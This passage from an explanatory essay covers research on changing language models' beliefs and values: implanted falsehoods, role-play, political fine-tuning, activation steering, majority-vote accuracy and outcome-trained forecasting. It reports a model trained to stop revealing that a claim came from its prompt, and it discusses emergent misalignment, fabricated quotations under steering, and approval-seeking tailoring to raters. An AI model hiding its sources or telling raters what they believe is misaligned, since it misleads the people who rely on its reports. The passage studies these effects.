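Part of the rise comes from the model no longer mentioning the source. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on the supplied falsehood in 30% of responses, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8% of responses. A model that writes "according to the information provided" and then plans a Himalayan itinerary is following an instruction, and it may still be following one if it stops writing that phrase.

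The models were asked whether they were sure, then told that authoritative references contradicted them. Models given ordinary retraining on a single falsehood kept asserting it more often than the model that received the falsehood in its prompt, though that model kept asserting it more often than an ordinary prompted model.

Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing its prompt, rewarding it for acting on the fact without naming the source. The belief rate rose further. But they warn that this trained the model directly on their main measure, so it may have learned to hide the source without believing the fact any more than before. The measure is therefore much less useful as a test of belief after this training.

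They therefore also used a method that translates activity in the middle of the network into words. When the original model processed a false statement, the method often produced words such as "false" and "incorrect". In the trained models, a falsehood in the labelled part of the prompt produced no more of these words than a true statement did. This makes it less likely that the trained models were simply play-acting, at least for small models and invented facts similar to those in training.

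### Playing a character and holding its beliefs

Role-play is closer to adopting a viewpoint than a claim about cakes is, because a character has many beliefs at once. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested 15 historical characters, ten of them real people. For each character, the researchers collected 120 false statements that the character would have accepted and 120 false ones on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether.

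The first method was a prompt describing the character, which made the model identify as that person every time. The second was fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice. A third, more intensive method trained the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's outlook, then trained it on descriptions of itself as the character.

For comparison, the study included emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The examples here were bad medical advice. The table shows results for Llama 3.3. On the probe's scale, 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones.

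| Training | Movement toward "true" on the probe | Defends the false claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim in other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning on answers in character changed what the model said much more than what it treated as true. When asked "Are you sure?", it often withdrew its claim but kept speaking as the character. It defended true statements from the character's era 65% of the time, so it had no general habit of backing down. Intensive training had a greater effect on what the models treated as true, and it also made them deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

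The comparison exaggerates the effect of emergent misalignment on the probe. The 0.28 covers only denials of historical atrocities and praise for people who committed them, the two kinds of statement that moved furthest, whereas the character figures cover all the false beliefs of the era. Neutral statements barely moved. The probe may also measure how plausible or coherent a statement seems rather than whether the model takes it to be true. Still, the probe and the behavioural test partly agreed. Fine-tuned models defended about 7% of the statements that scored one standard deviation below average on the probe and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

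Prompts barely moved the truth probe in this study, whereas Slocum and colleagues found that prompts could move it a long way. The content of the prompts probably explains the difference. Slocum's team argued in their prompts that a particular claim was true. A prompt that tells a model to be Darwin gives it a reason to talk as if the aether existed, but no evidence that the aether did exist.

Another of their experiments supports this distinction. They trained a model on conversations that followed an instruction to pretend a falsehood was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the falsehood. Training on similar conversations without the instruction had implanted it. They suspect that the model learned the falsehood as part of a role, which left its normal character unchanged. So training a model to perform a viewpoint may not change what it believes.

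### Retraining a model's politics

A small amount of political text can move a model's answers. *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?* (Blumenthal, 2024) describes research at the University of Southern California in which as few as 100 examples shifted the answers of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, including on topics the examples didn't cover.

More recently, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) reports such shifts without any openly partisan training text. The researchers wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude answer them in dry academic prose, once from a free-market position and once from a left-leaning one. The answers named no parties or politicians, and every dataset passed OpenAI's moderation. The researchers retrained GPT-4.1 on one dataset at a time, and a judge model then rated the political lean of its answers on other subjects.

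Training on right-leaning economics moved the models' answers to the right on most subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, and training on left-leaning economics moved them to the left. The shift even reached everyday topics such as holiday planning, while accuracy on school mathematics stayed within one percentage point. This suggests that the training led the models to answer other questions as the sort of person who would give such economic advice. One would expect this from the mixture of authors described earlier.

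Retraining moved the answers further than putting examples in the prompt did. But Graham and colleagues put only five examples in each prompt, whereas they made four passes through all 200 when retraining. More examples generally move a prompted model further, so a longer prompt might reduce the difference.

Their test of extreme views suggests that something else also changed. The table shows how extreme the answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1, to leading questions that invited hard-right or hard-left views.

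| Model | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before retraining | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Retrained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Retrained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The model retrained on right-leaning economics gave more extreme answers to left-wing questions too, which a purely conservative outlook can't explain. The training may also have made the model more willing to go along with leading questions, so these scores alone are poor evidence of a new ideology. The lean on ordinary subjects is better evidence, because the two datasets moved it in opposite directions.

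Cultural tastes carried over less predictably. After training on 100 answers that favoured country music, GPT-4.1 scored 0.65 on the hard-right questions, more than twice its score after training on right-leaning economics. But *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) found no such pattern in versions of Qwen 2.5 trained to support either coastal or southern American teams. The two versions gave similar ratings on most of the nine political questions, showed no clear liberal or conservative lean, and occasionally gave radical answers. Country music may be a stronger political signal in the training text than a football team, though the studies also used different models and questions.

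A third experiment provides some causal evidence, which comparisons between existing models lack. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) further trained one Qwen3 model on political articles from Wikipedia and another on matched articles from Grokipedia, which Musk's company generates with Grok. The models then debated simulated users, and the study recorded whose positions they adopted. The Wikipedia version, like the original model, was more receptive to users on the left. The Grokipedia version was more receptive to users on the right, especially the radical right.

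Only the text differed, so the text caused the reversal. However, the result concerns how easily a model can be persuaded, not its default position. The political experiments also mostly measured answers, and did not subject the new outlook to the tests of belief depth that Slocum and colleagues applied to single facts.

### Changing internal activity directly

Researchers can also steer a model without retraining it, by changing its internal activity while it writes. The activity at one point in the network is a long list of numbers, v. As Bigelow and colleagues describe the general method, researchers find a direction d associated with some concept and replace v with

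v + m × d

where m sets the strength and sign of the push. One way to find d is to average the activity over examples that express the concept, average it over examples that express the opposite, and subtract.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to look for a partisan direction in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. When asked which party an author belonged to, the model was right 64.4% of the time. A probe of its internal activity did much better. Given one random Republican tweet and one random Democratic tweet, the probe could tell which was which about 94% of the time, so the model evidently represented more about partisanship than its answers showed.

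Tam then pushed the model to the left or right while it completed 150 political sentences. Pushed left, it completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal and fairer coverage, but a push to the right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers", attributed to a Republican congressman. Tam could not find any record of him saying it. Other completions contained made-up quotations from real politicians and doctors.

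The control was less precise than this example suggests. Tam prints five sentences in full, and the one beginning "Repealing Obamacare would" turned into an argument against repeal whether the model was pushed left or right. On expanding the Supreme Court, pushing the model left produced an invented warning from Barack Obama against the idea, while pushing it right produced text that ended by calling a larger court constitutional. The direction came from politicians' tweets, so it may capture how each party talks, including whom it quotes, as much as what it believes. Removing the direction didn't make the model neutral either, since the resulting text called Medicare for All a step back for patient care.

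Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) report in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* that steering models with differences between averages reliably moved their positions on the Political Compass Test in English, French, Romanian, Slovenian and Turkish. Training on neutral text can also move a model's position on that test, so a shift is weak evidence of a new outlook. This kind of steering is best seen as a stronger version of a prompt, because it can bring out a representation that already exists but doesn't change the network's stored knowledge.

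### Facts have anchors that values lack

Most of the evidence on belief depth concerns isolated claims. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that connected systems of belief, and beliefs about what is right, remain to be tested. Putting 20 falsehoods into one model doesn't test a connected system, because claims about Roman concrete and a golfer's contract are unrelated, while the parts of a worldview support or conflict with one another.

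Factual beliefs should arguably be harder to change than values, because a model can compare a false claim's consequences with the rest of its knowledge. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, the planets could not keep stable orbits, so someone who wanted a consistent model would have to change much of astronomy as well. A falsehood becomes harder to maintain as it connects to more facts. As an invented example, suppose that a model has a one-in-ten chance of noticing a contradiction at each connected fact. The falsehood would escape notice 73% of the time with three connected facts, but only 12% of the time with twenty.

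Measurements can't contradict a value such as the view that liberty matters more than equality, so a developer could reverse that ranking without making the model's factual knowledge inconsistent.

The evidence is consistent with this argument but doesn't establish it. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the brittle ones, and the probability that a model gave a false answer before retraining explained roughly 60% of the variation in how well the claim took hold. But the inverse-square law is very often repeated as well as being well connected to other knowledge, and repetition alone could make it hard to dislodge. A better test would compare two falsehoods to which a model assigns equally low probability, one with many more consequences than the other.

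Training on a couple of hundred economics answers was enough to shift a model's politics, whereas implanting a false fact typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. This is at best suggestive evidence that values are easier to change than factual beliefs, since the experiments used different models, kinds of text and standards of success. There is also evidence against it, because denials of historical atrocities were among the statements that emergent misalignment moved furthest toward "true", even though they are factual claims with a mass of evidence against them.

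Values can't be set arbitrarily either, because they have to fit with one another and models learn them in familiar combinations. That is why an authoritarian-left persona was hard to produce with a prompt. Ideologies also contain factual claims, for example about whether tax cuts pay for themselves. An untested prediction of this argument is that retraining could instil an ideology's priorities quite deeply, while its factual claims would persist only where they didn't contradict well-established knowledge.

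The strong reading of "arbitrary" requires that a model can be made to reason and act from any viewpoint throughout, not just voice it. Training on synthetic documents comes close to this for single, plausible claims, and intensive character training partly achieves it for a historical person. The claim that it can be done for any belief system is much larger. A libertarian model would need few false beliefs about the physical world, if any, but a model that sincerely held the Earth to be 6,000 years old would have to reject radioactive dating and much of geology, or keep explaining them away. People do manage to explain such evidence away, and retrained models sometimes defended an implanted falsehood by calling the contradiction a matter of nuance. It is not yet known whether a model could keep doing this across a whole worldview, so the second step of the argument against trusting models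 remains unproven in its strong form.

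## Why a model can be more accurate than its sources and still share their errors

Even when nobody steers a model, its default answers come largely from imitating the human writing it was trained on. Whether those answers can be more accurate than the writing depends on the kinds of mistake the writing contains.

### A hidden majority vote

Much of the research on this question starts from *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which gave that name to cases where a model outperforms every expert it learned from. The paper first proves that plain imitation can't achieve this. Suppose several experts contribute equally to the training text, and a model learns perfectly how often each answer occurs. This is the mixture of authors described earlier, with equal weights, so the model's probability for each answer is the average of the experts' probabilities. If software draws answers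 at random with these probabilities, the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score.

A model can make fewer errors than its sources if the software favours the most likely answer. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software draws answers at random according to the model's probabilities, and near 0 it almost always takes the most likely one. Suppose that in each chess position two of three players find the best move and the third blunders, but a different player blunders each time. Random draws would copy a blunder one time in three, while taking the most likely move would avoid them all, because it acts as a majority vote among the players.

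To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to predict the next move in games from Lichess, an online chess site. Each network learned only from games by players below a certain rating, and its training data included the moves and results but not the ratings. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength.

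The networks limited to players below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature near 0. For the network limited to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 raised the share of moves that Stockfish ranked best from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players lose through occasional blunders that most other weak players would have avoided.

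The network limited to players below 1500 did not surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were too alike, because the moves in common positions varied less than in the other two collections. In their explanation, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Stronger players tend to miss the same things. The explanation rests on only three networks, and the measure of variety leaves out most positions from the middle of a game. Zhang and colleagues also say that the effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

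### Independent and shared mistakes

The mathematics of such votes is much older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces it to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his theorem on majority decisions in 1785. Suppose n sources answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability p. For odd n, the chance that most of them are right is

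P(majority right) = Σ [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum covers every number k of correct sources greater than n/2.

| Number of sources | Majority right if each source is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each source is wrong 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

In the last column, something pushes every source toward the same wrong answer. With 101 sources, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding more sources makes a wrong majority even more likely.

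Real text mixes both cases. Suppose each source is right 65% of the time on most questions, but only 15% of the time on the one in ten where a common misconception misleads most people. Each source is then right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of 101 sources gets almost all the ordinary questions right and almost all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 90% of the time. The vote is much more accurate than any single source, but most sources share nearly every mistake it still makes, so adding more sources like these would barely help.

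Dietrich and List (2004) prove a general version of this limit in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In their example, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, so adding jurors only brings the verdict closer to the best possible reading of that evidence, which in this case is wrong. As the jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. This happens even if the jurors don't influence one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a shared language, shared concepts and shared methods can also make people's errors coincide.

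Even a weak connection between sources uses up most of the benefit of having many. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the number of independent voters to which n correlated voters are equivalent as

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

where γ is the correlation between any two votes. If γ is 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones.

### Three routes past the sources

Voting is only one way for a model to surpass its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways and tests each in an artificial world. The researchers built this world by replacing the names in a network of real facts with invented ones, so that no model could already know the answers. They then trained models on paragraphs about the world written by simulated experts, each with some true beliefs and some false ones.

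*Removing noise* again works by majority vote, which requires the experts to cover the same questions and make independent mistakes. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. The correct answer can win without a majority if the wrong answers are scattered. If 20 experts name the right city and the other 80 spread their guesses over 40 cities, each wrong city gets about two votes.

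*Picking the right expert* works when people write mostly about what they know. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both only if

E[(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here r is an expert's score on a question, g is the probability that the text on that question came from that expert, and E is the average over questions. So the expert who does better on a question must also be more likely to write about it. Each simulated expert in this test knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain areas. When there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about those areas, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

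Abreu and colleagues propose this route for cases where non-experts share misconceptions. But the procedure they describe still replaces true beliefs with random false ones, so the experiment doesn't show that expert writing can outweigh a popular misconception. The condition also looks doubtful for contested subjects, where people often write because they care strongly. Believers in a conspiracy theory may write far more about it than the experts who dismiss it.

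*Combining skills* means answering a question that no single expert could. One expert might know where a painter was born and another who governs that town, and the model has to name the governor of the painter's birthplace. To do this, it must have learned a common structure that connects the experts' knowledge. Combining skills proved much harder than the other two routes. After training on 80,000 combined facts of the kind a single expert could know, the model correctly answered 34% of questions that crossed between experts, while a simple statistical shortcut got 20%. More varied phrasing raised the model's score to 37%, and letting it write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%.

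### Consistent errors in training text

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared scattered and consistent errors. He trained networks on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one collection and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another. He added up the probability that a network gave to the correct solution and to every possible wrong one, and measured the correct solution's share of that total. A network that merely copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

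The network with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% against random errors but 48.8% against the consistent rule, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long. Networks with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast. When the network wrote solutions by choosing the most likely token each time, it solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones.

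Frequency also mattered. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the smallest network favoured the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. One false rule of a different design fared somewhat worse against the truth, for reasons Krestnikov could not establish, so consistency doesn't protect every false rule. These were small networks trained on artificial mathematics, but the result fits the voting arithmetic.

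### Which errors writers share

Slips such as a misremembered date or a misplaced decimal point are probably close to independent from one writer to the next. Local ignorance also does little damage, because someone in Leeds who is wrong about bus fares in Lyon is unlikely to write about them as often as people in Lyon do. A model can therefore be more accurate than most individual writers on such matters.

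The moral assumptions of a period are a different case, as talkie's judgement of interracial marriage shows. Thousands of authors can repeat the same assumption because they grew up with it, so their agreement adds little evidence that it is right. But the jury theorems apply only to questions with a correct answer. If a dispute is purely about values and has no correct answer, the vote only identifies the most common view, and calling that view an error requires a further moral argument.

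Professional fashions can have a similar effect. If most members of a profession learned the same method from the same textbooks, a hundred of their articles may all contain the same unexamined assumption. Counting the articles as a hundred independent judgements would greatly overstate the evidence.

Publication can create a shared error even when the researchers work independently. Suppose 100 teams test a treatment that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of finding a benefit by luck. About five will find a benefit. If journals publish those five results and only three of the 95 negative ones, the published results will favour the treatment by five to three. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) points out that this selection also shapes the training data of AI systems meant to do science.

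Some evidence suggests that models have absorbed this habit. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the research puzzles behind recent papers and asked them for hypotheses. The papers' human authors predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors predicted no effect, none of the models did.

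Bao and colleagues suggest publication bias as one possible reason that models rarely propose negative hypotheses (that an effect is absent). Post-training is a less likely explanation, because base models did not consistently propose more negative hypotheses than post-trained ones. A model that rarely proposes negative hypotheses could still judge correctly whether an effect exists.

### Why more text doesn't remove a shared error

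More text of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of what its authors tend to write. If 60% of them make the same mistake, about 60% of a sample ten times as large will still contain it. Always choosing the most likely answer then makes the mistake look unanimous, as it did with the 70–30 split over nuclear power.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models, especially the more accurate ones, tend to make the same mistakes, so polling several of them helps less than one might hope.

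### When a model can side with the minority

The training text often contains dissenters' evidence as well as the majority's opinion. A model that gave more weight to the better-supported documents could therefore reach a better answer than most of the writers did.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) showed that training can lead a model to give more weight to reliable sources. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, then trained a model on questions and answers about them, along with definitions linking each alias to a person. Definitions marked with one meaningless tag always agreed with the answers, while those marked with another never did. When the researchers later trained the model on new definitions, it learned more from those with the reliable tag. The effect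 was small but grew with model size.

Giving more weight to reliable sources helps only up to a point, because the model learned which sources are reliable from how well they agree with the rest of its training text. A writer who is right when nearly everyone else is wrong will look unreliable on that question, and has to gain credibility by being right on other questions. Repetition can also outweigh credibility. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models shown conflicting claims generally favoured the more credible source, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference.

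Links between claims give the truth another advantage. When Krestnikov added checks that connected the false rule to other kinds of problem, the smallest network favoured the correct answer in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 47.2%, and the 86-million-parameter network rose from 51.4% to 60.5%. He had only a cruder measure for this test, which can exaggerate such preferences, but the direction of the change supports the earlier argument that falsehoods are harder to maintain when they are connected to many other claims.

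Large models also make better use of the literature than a simple average would. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models predict the results of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, from plans researchers had registered in advance. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers released after its training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers.

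When the model forecast that one effect would be a full unit larger than another, the actual difference was about 0.86 units on average. The forecasts were therefore modestly too extreme, as one would expect from a model that had learned from inflated published results. Vivalt's test doesn't show how the model corrected for such inflation, if it did, and post-training may have contributed as much to any correction as the training text.

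A model may also have learned about publication bias, since researchers have written about it for decades. It could then distrust a published majority of five to three, even though it has never seen the other 92 trials. But it would equally distrust the same published record for a treatment that works. To tell which treatment works, it would need results that are missing from the text, which reinforcement learning on real outcomes might supply.

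## Training models on the outcomes of real events

Questions about elections, court rulings and inflation eventually get answers that don't depend on what most writers expected. Outcome training, a form of reinforcement learning, uses those answers to score a model's attempts. The model attempts a task several times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers have studied outcome training mainly through forecasting, because a forecast is easy to score once the event is over.

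### From a question to a reward

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski et al., 2026) gives the example of training a model to forecast whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026.

1. The researchers choose a question with a clear yes-or-no answer and set a cutoff date, here January 15, 2026.
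2. They give the model only news published up to the cutoff. The event must also come after the model's own training text ends, so that the model can't remember the result.
3. The model reasons in writing and ends with a probability. It makes eight attempts, which differ because the software draws the words at random.
4. A separate system, which never sees the forecasts, looks up the result in later news and records 1 for yes or 0 for no.
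5. Each forecast earns a reward, such as its Brier score with a minus sign in front. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, so lower is better.
6. Training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, along with the reasoning that led to them, and makes the others less likely.

Suppose a model's four attempts at forecasting an event give 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, with an average of 0.30. Lower scores are better, so training favours the 60% and 80% forecasts, and the 80% forecast most of all. The researchers don't have to wait for the results because the events are already over.

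### Why accurate probabilities score best

Suppose that events of some kind happen with frequency q, and a model gives each of them probability p. Its score is (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it doesn't, so the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model can't change the second term. The first term is zero only if p equals q, so the best strategy is to state the true frequency, and exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

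Suppose newspapers report the openings of new railway lines much more prominently than delays. A model trained on those newspapers forecasts an 80% chance that a line will open in the year announced, but only 55% of lines do. Its expected squared error is (0.80 − 0.55)² + 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.31, compared with 0.2475 for a forecast of 55%. Outcome training therefore rewards a move toward 55%, even if every journalist in the training text shares the mistake. A model that could also predict which lines would be late could reduce its error further.

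### When people supply the reward

Approval is a different kind of reward, because raters judge an answer by what they already believe. If the people rating the railway forecasts read the same newspapers, they may find 80% the most convincing answer. Suppose a rater believes the probability is r, and approval falls as (p − r)² grows, where p is the model's answer. The model then gets the most approval by answering r, whatever happens to the railways.

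Training on human approval can also teach a model to tailor its answers to the rater. If one rater thinks an event is 80% likely and another thinks it is 30% likely, a model that can guess from the prompt who is asking will get higher ratings by giving each their own number than by telling both 55%. Raters usually judge many other qualities, such as clarity, so this incentive won't necessarily lead to tailoring.

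Replacing the human rater with another language model doesn't remove the incentive. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) point out that a model used as a judge only re-evaluates the information the forecaster already had, and can pass on its own biases. In outcome training, the system that looks up the results has new information from after the cutoff.

However, that system is usually a language model reading the news. *Future-as-Label* used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Occasional misreadings only add noise, but if the press consistently misreported some kind of event, outcome training would reward the model for predicting the false reports. The choice of questions also depends on what the press covers.

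### Forecasts before and after training

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. In a later run they added 100,000 software-generated questions. Each prompt contained news headlines from before a randomly chosen date. The model saw the questions in chronological order, and saw each only once because repeating them led it to memorise the results.

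*Future-as-Label*, from January 2026, used a similar method to train Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result, which is also a proper scoring rule. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, from August of the same year, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions. The table shows the results on questions the models had not trained on. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model states and how often the events happen, so a model has no error on its 70% forecasts if 70% of them come true.

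| Model and test questions | Brier score, before | Brier score, after | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.089 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-32B, 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-32B, 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 965 generated from news | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.110 | 0.057 |

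Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because some sets of questions are harder than others. The 14-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed OpenAI's much larger o1 (0.202), but Polymarket's prices, at 0.151, were far more accurate than either. The 14-billion-parameter model's "after" score combines seven forecasts per question. A version trained on only the first 10,000 questions scored 0.199 with a single forecast per question.

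In a simulation, the researchers had the 14-billion-parameter model bet one share on every test question and estimated a profit of $52, compared with $39 for o1. A model can be less accurate than the market and still make money if it sometimes identifies a wrong price. The simulation charged a cent per trade for costs and assumed every bet could be placed near the last quoted price.

The second row shows the largest improvement, with the Brier score down 27% and the calibration error roughly halved. But always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the untrained Qwen3-32B was hardly better than a model with no information. Taking the median of seven untrained forecasts only improved its score to 0.239, so the gain didn't come from averaging out random variation. The trained model also beat an untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211.

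Training gpt-oss-120b with the Brier reward seems to have taught it mainly how high its probabilities should be, and only a little about which events were more likely. Its calibration error fell by almost half, and it gave many more low probabilities, on a test where only 28.5% of the events happened. But given one event that happened and one that didn't, it assigned the higher probability to the right one 75.1% of the time, up only slightly from 72.5% before this training.

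That is the kind of correction needed in the railway example. But the model may only have learned that most questions of this type resolve as "no", which would help on similar questions without changing its views on railways or tariffs.

The lead researchers on all three studies work for Lightning Rod Labs, which has an interest in the results because it advertises forecasting models that it can train for particular fields (Lightning Rod Labs, 2026).

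A second company, the forecasting start-up Mantic, describes a similar experiment in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions and tested it on a 2025 tournament. On the scale used, always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Without Mantic's research reports and forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7.

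The trained model also made different mistakes from the leading general models. The best mixture of five forecasts took two from it and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. This suggests that training on outcomes can reduce the overlap in errors that limits the benefit of polling several models. However, Mantic seems to have chosen the mixture using the test questions, which would exaggerate the mixture's benefit.

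The OpenForecaster project trained models on questions without fixed answer options, generated from daily news. *Curating the Future* reports that training on the raw questions made performance worse, and that the questions helped only after careful selection. According to the project's summary, *OpenForecaster*, the improved calibration carried over to general-knowledge and science questions unrelated to forecasting. The model's forecasts also contradicted one another less often in most of the ways tested. They did worse on one basic test, though, because the probabilities of an event and its opposite were further from adding up to 100%.

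### Agents that gather their own evidence

In most of these experiments, the researchers collected the news before training began, so the reward could improve how a model used evidence but not how it searched for it. In two studies from October 2026, the models did the searching themselves during training.

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026), from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Amazon, trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model, on 1,028 events from Polymarket. The model searched a dated collection of news, read articles, ran calculations and gave each possible outcome a probability. It forecast most events on several dates, with more news available each time, and received a separate reward for each forecast.

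Its Brier score on new events fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These figures are higher than the earlier ones because they add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, on a scale from 0 to 2. A forecast that spread the probability evenly would score 0.771. The outcome the model rated most likely happened 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. The crowd typically gave the actual outcome about twice as much probability as the model did before training, and about one and a half times as much as the model did after training.

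To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that each version had found and swapped them.

| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Better articles improved the score by about 0.015, and better use of the same articles improved it by about 0.06, so roughly four fifths of the gain came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. With no articles (the last column), the untrained model did worse than an even spread of probabilities, which means its existing expectations were misleading or far too confident. The trained model did about as well as an even spread, so training had removed most of the harm from those expectations but hadn't added much useful knowledge.

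In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller open model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and let it search the live web. They report that it beat every leading model they tested, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than all of these models, and the market's prices scored 0.189.

The questions were harder than usual because the researchers kept only those with market prices between 10% and 90%. Even so, leading a group of forecasters who all do worse than a constant guess means little. The comparison with the same model before training is a stronger result. After training, the model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it answered almost every question instead of 79% of them. It also averaged 2.25 searches per question, down from 3.8.

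### Drift toward 0 and 100 percent

Turtel's team had their first serious problem in 2025, when their standard training method produced a model that put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. For a question on whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press appearance, the model's output described this as extremely unlikely and gave a probability of exactly 0.

The cause is a step that many developers use to keep training stable. The common algorithm GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides the result by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and a model makes two forecasts, 85% and 95%. Before that division, the higher forecast scores 0.02 better if the event happens (a squared error of 0.0025 against 0.0225). If the event doesn't happen, the higher forecast scores 0.18 worse (0.9025 against 0.7225).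 Over ten such events, nine small gains cancel out one large loss, so training doesn't push the model to become more confident.

Dividing by the spread of the scores makes every win and every loss the same size. If an event happens nine times out of ten, the higher forecast wins nine times out of ten, and its occasional loss is no longer large enough to offset those wins. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities up toward 100%, even though the scoring rule itself rewards accuracy.

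Without the division, only 7.9% of the forecasts in the 2025 study were at the extremes, but that version sometimes mixed Chinese into its English or wrote broken sentences. The researchers then penalised gibberish, text in other languages and missing explanations, which reduced both problems but didn't eliminate them. The same automatic scorer could add a bonus for the quality of the explanation, so the reward could depend slightly on the scorer's approval as well as on outcomes.

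Ye and colleagues trained with and without the division. The division steadily worsened the probabilities but barely changed how often the model's top choice was correct, so a developer who checked only the share of correct answers could easily miss the problem.

### Noisy single outcomes

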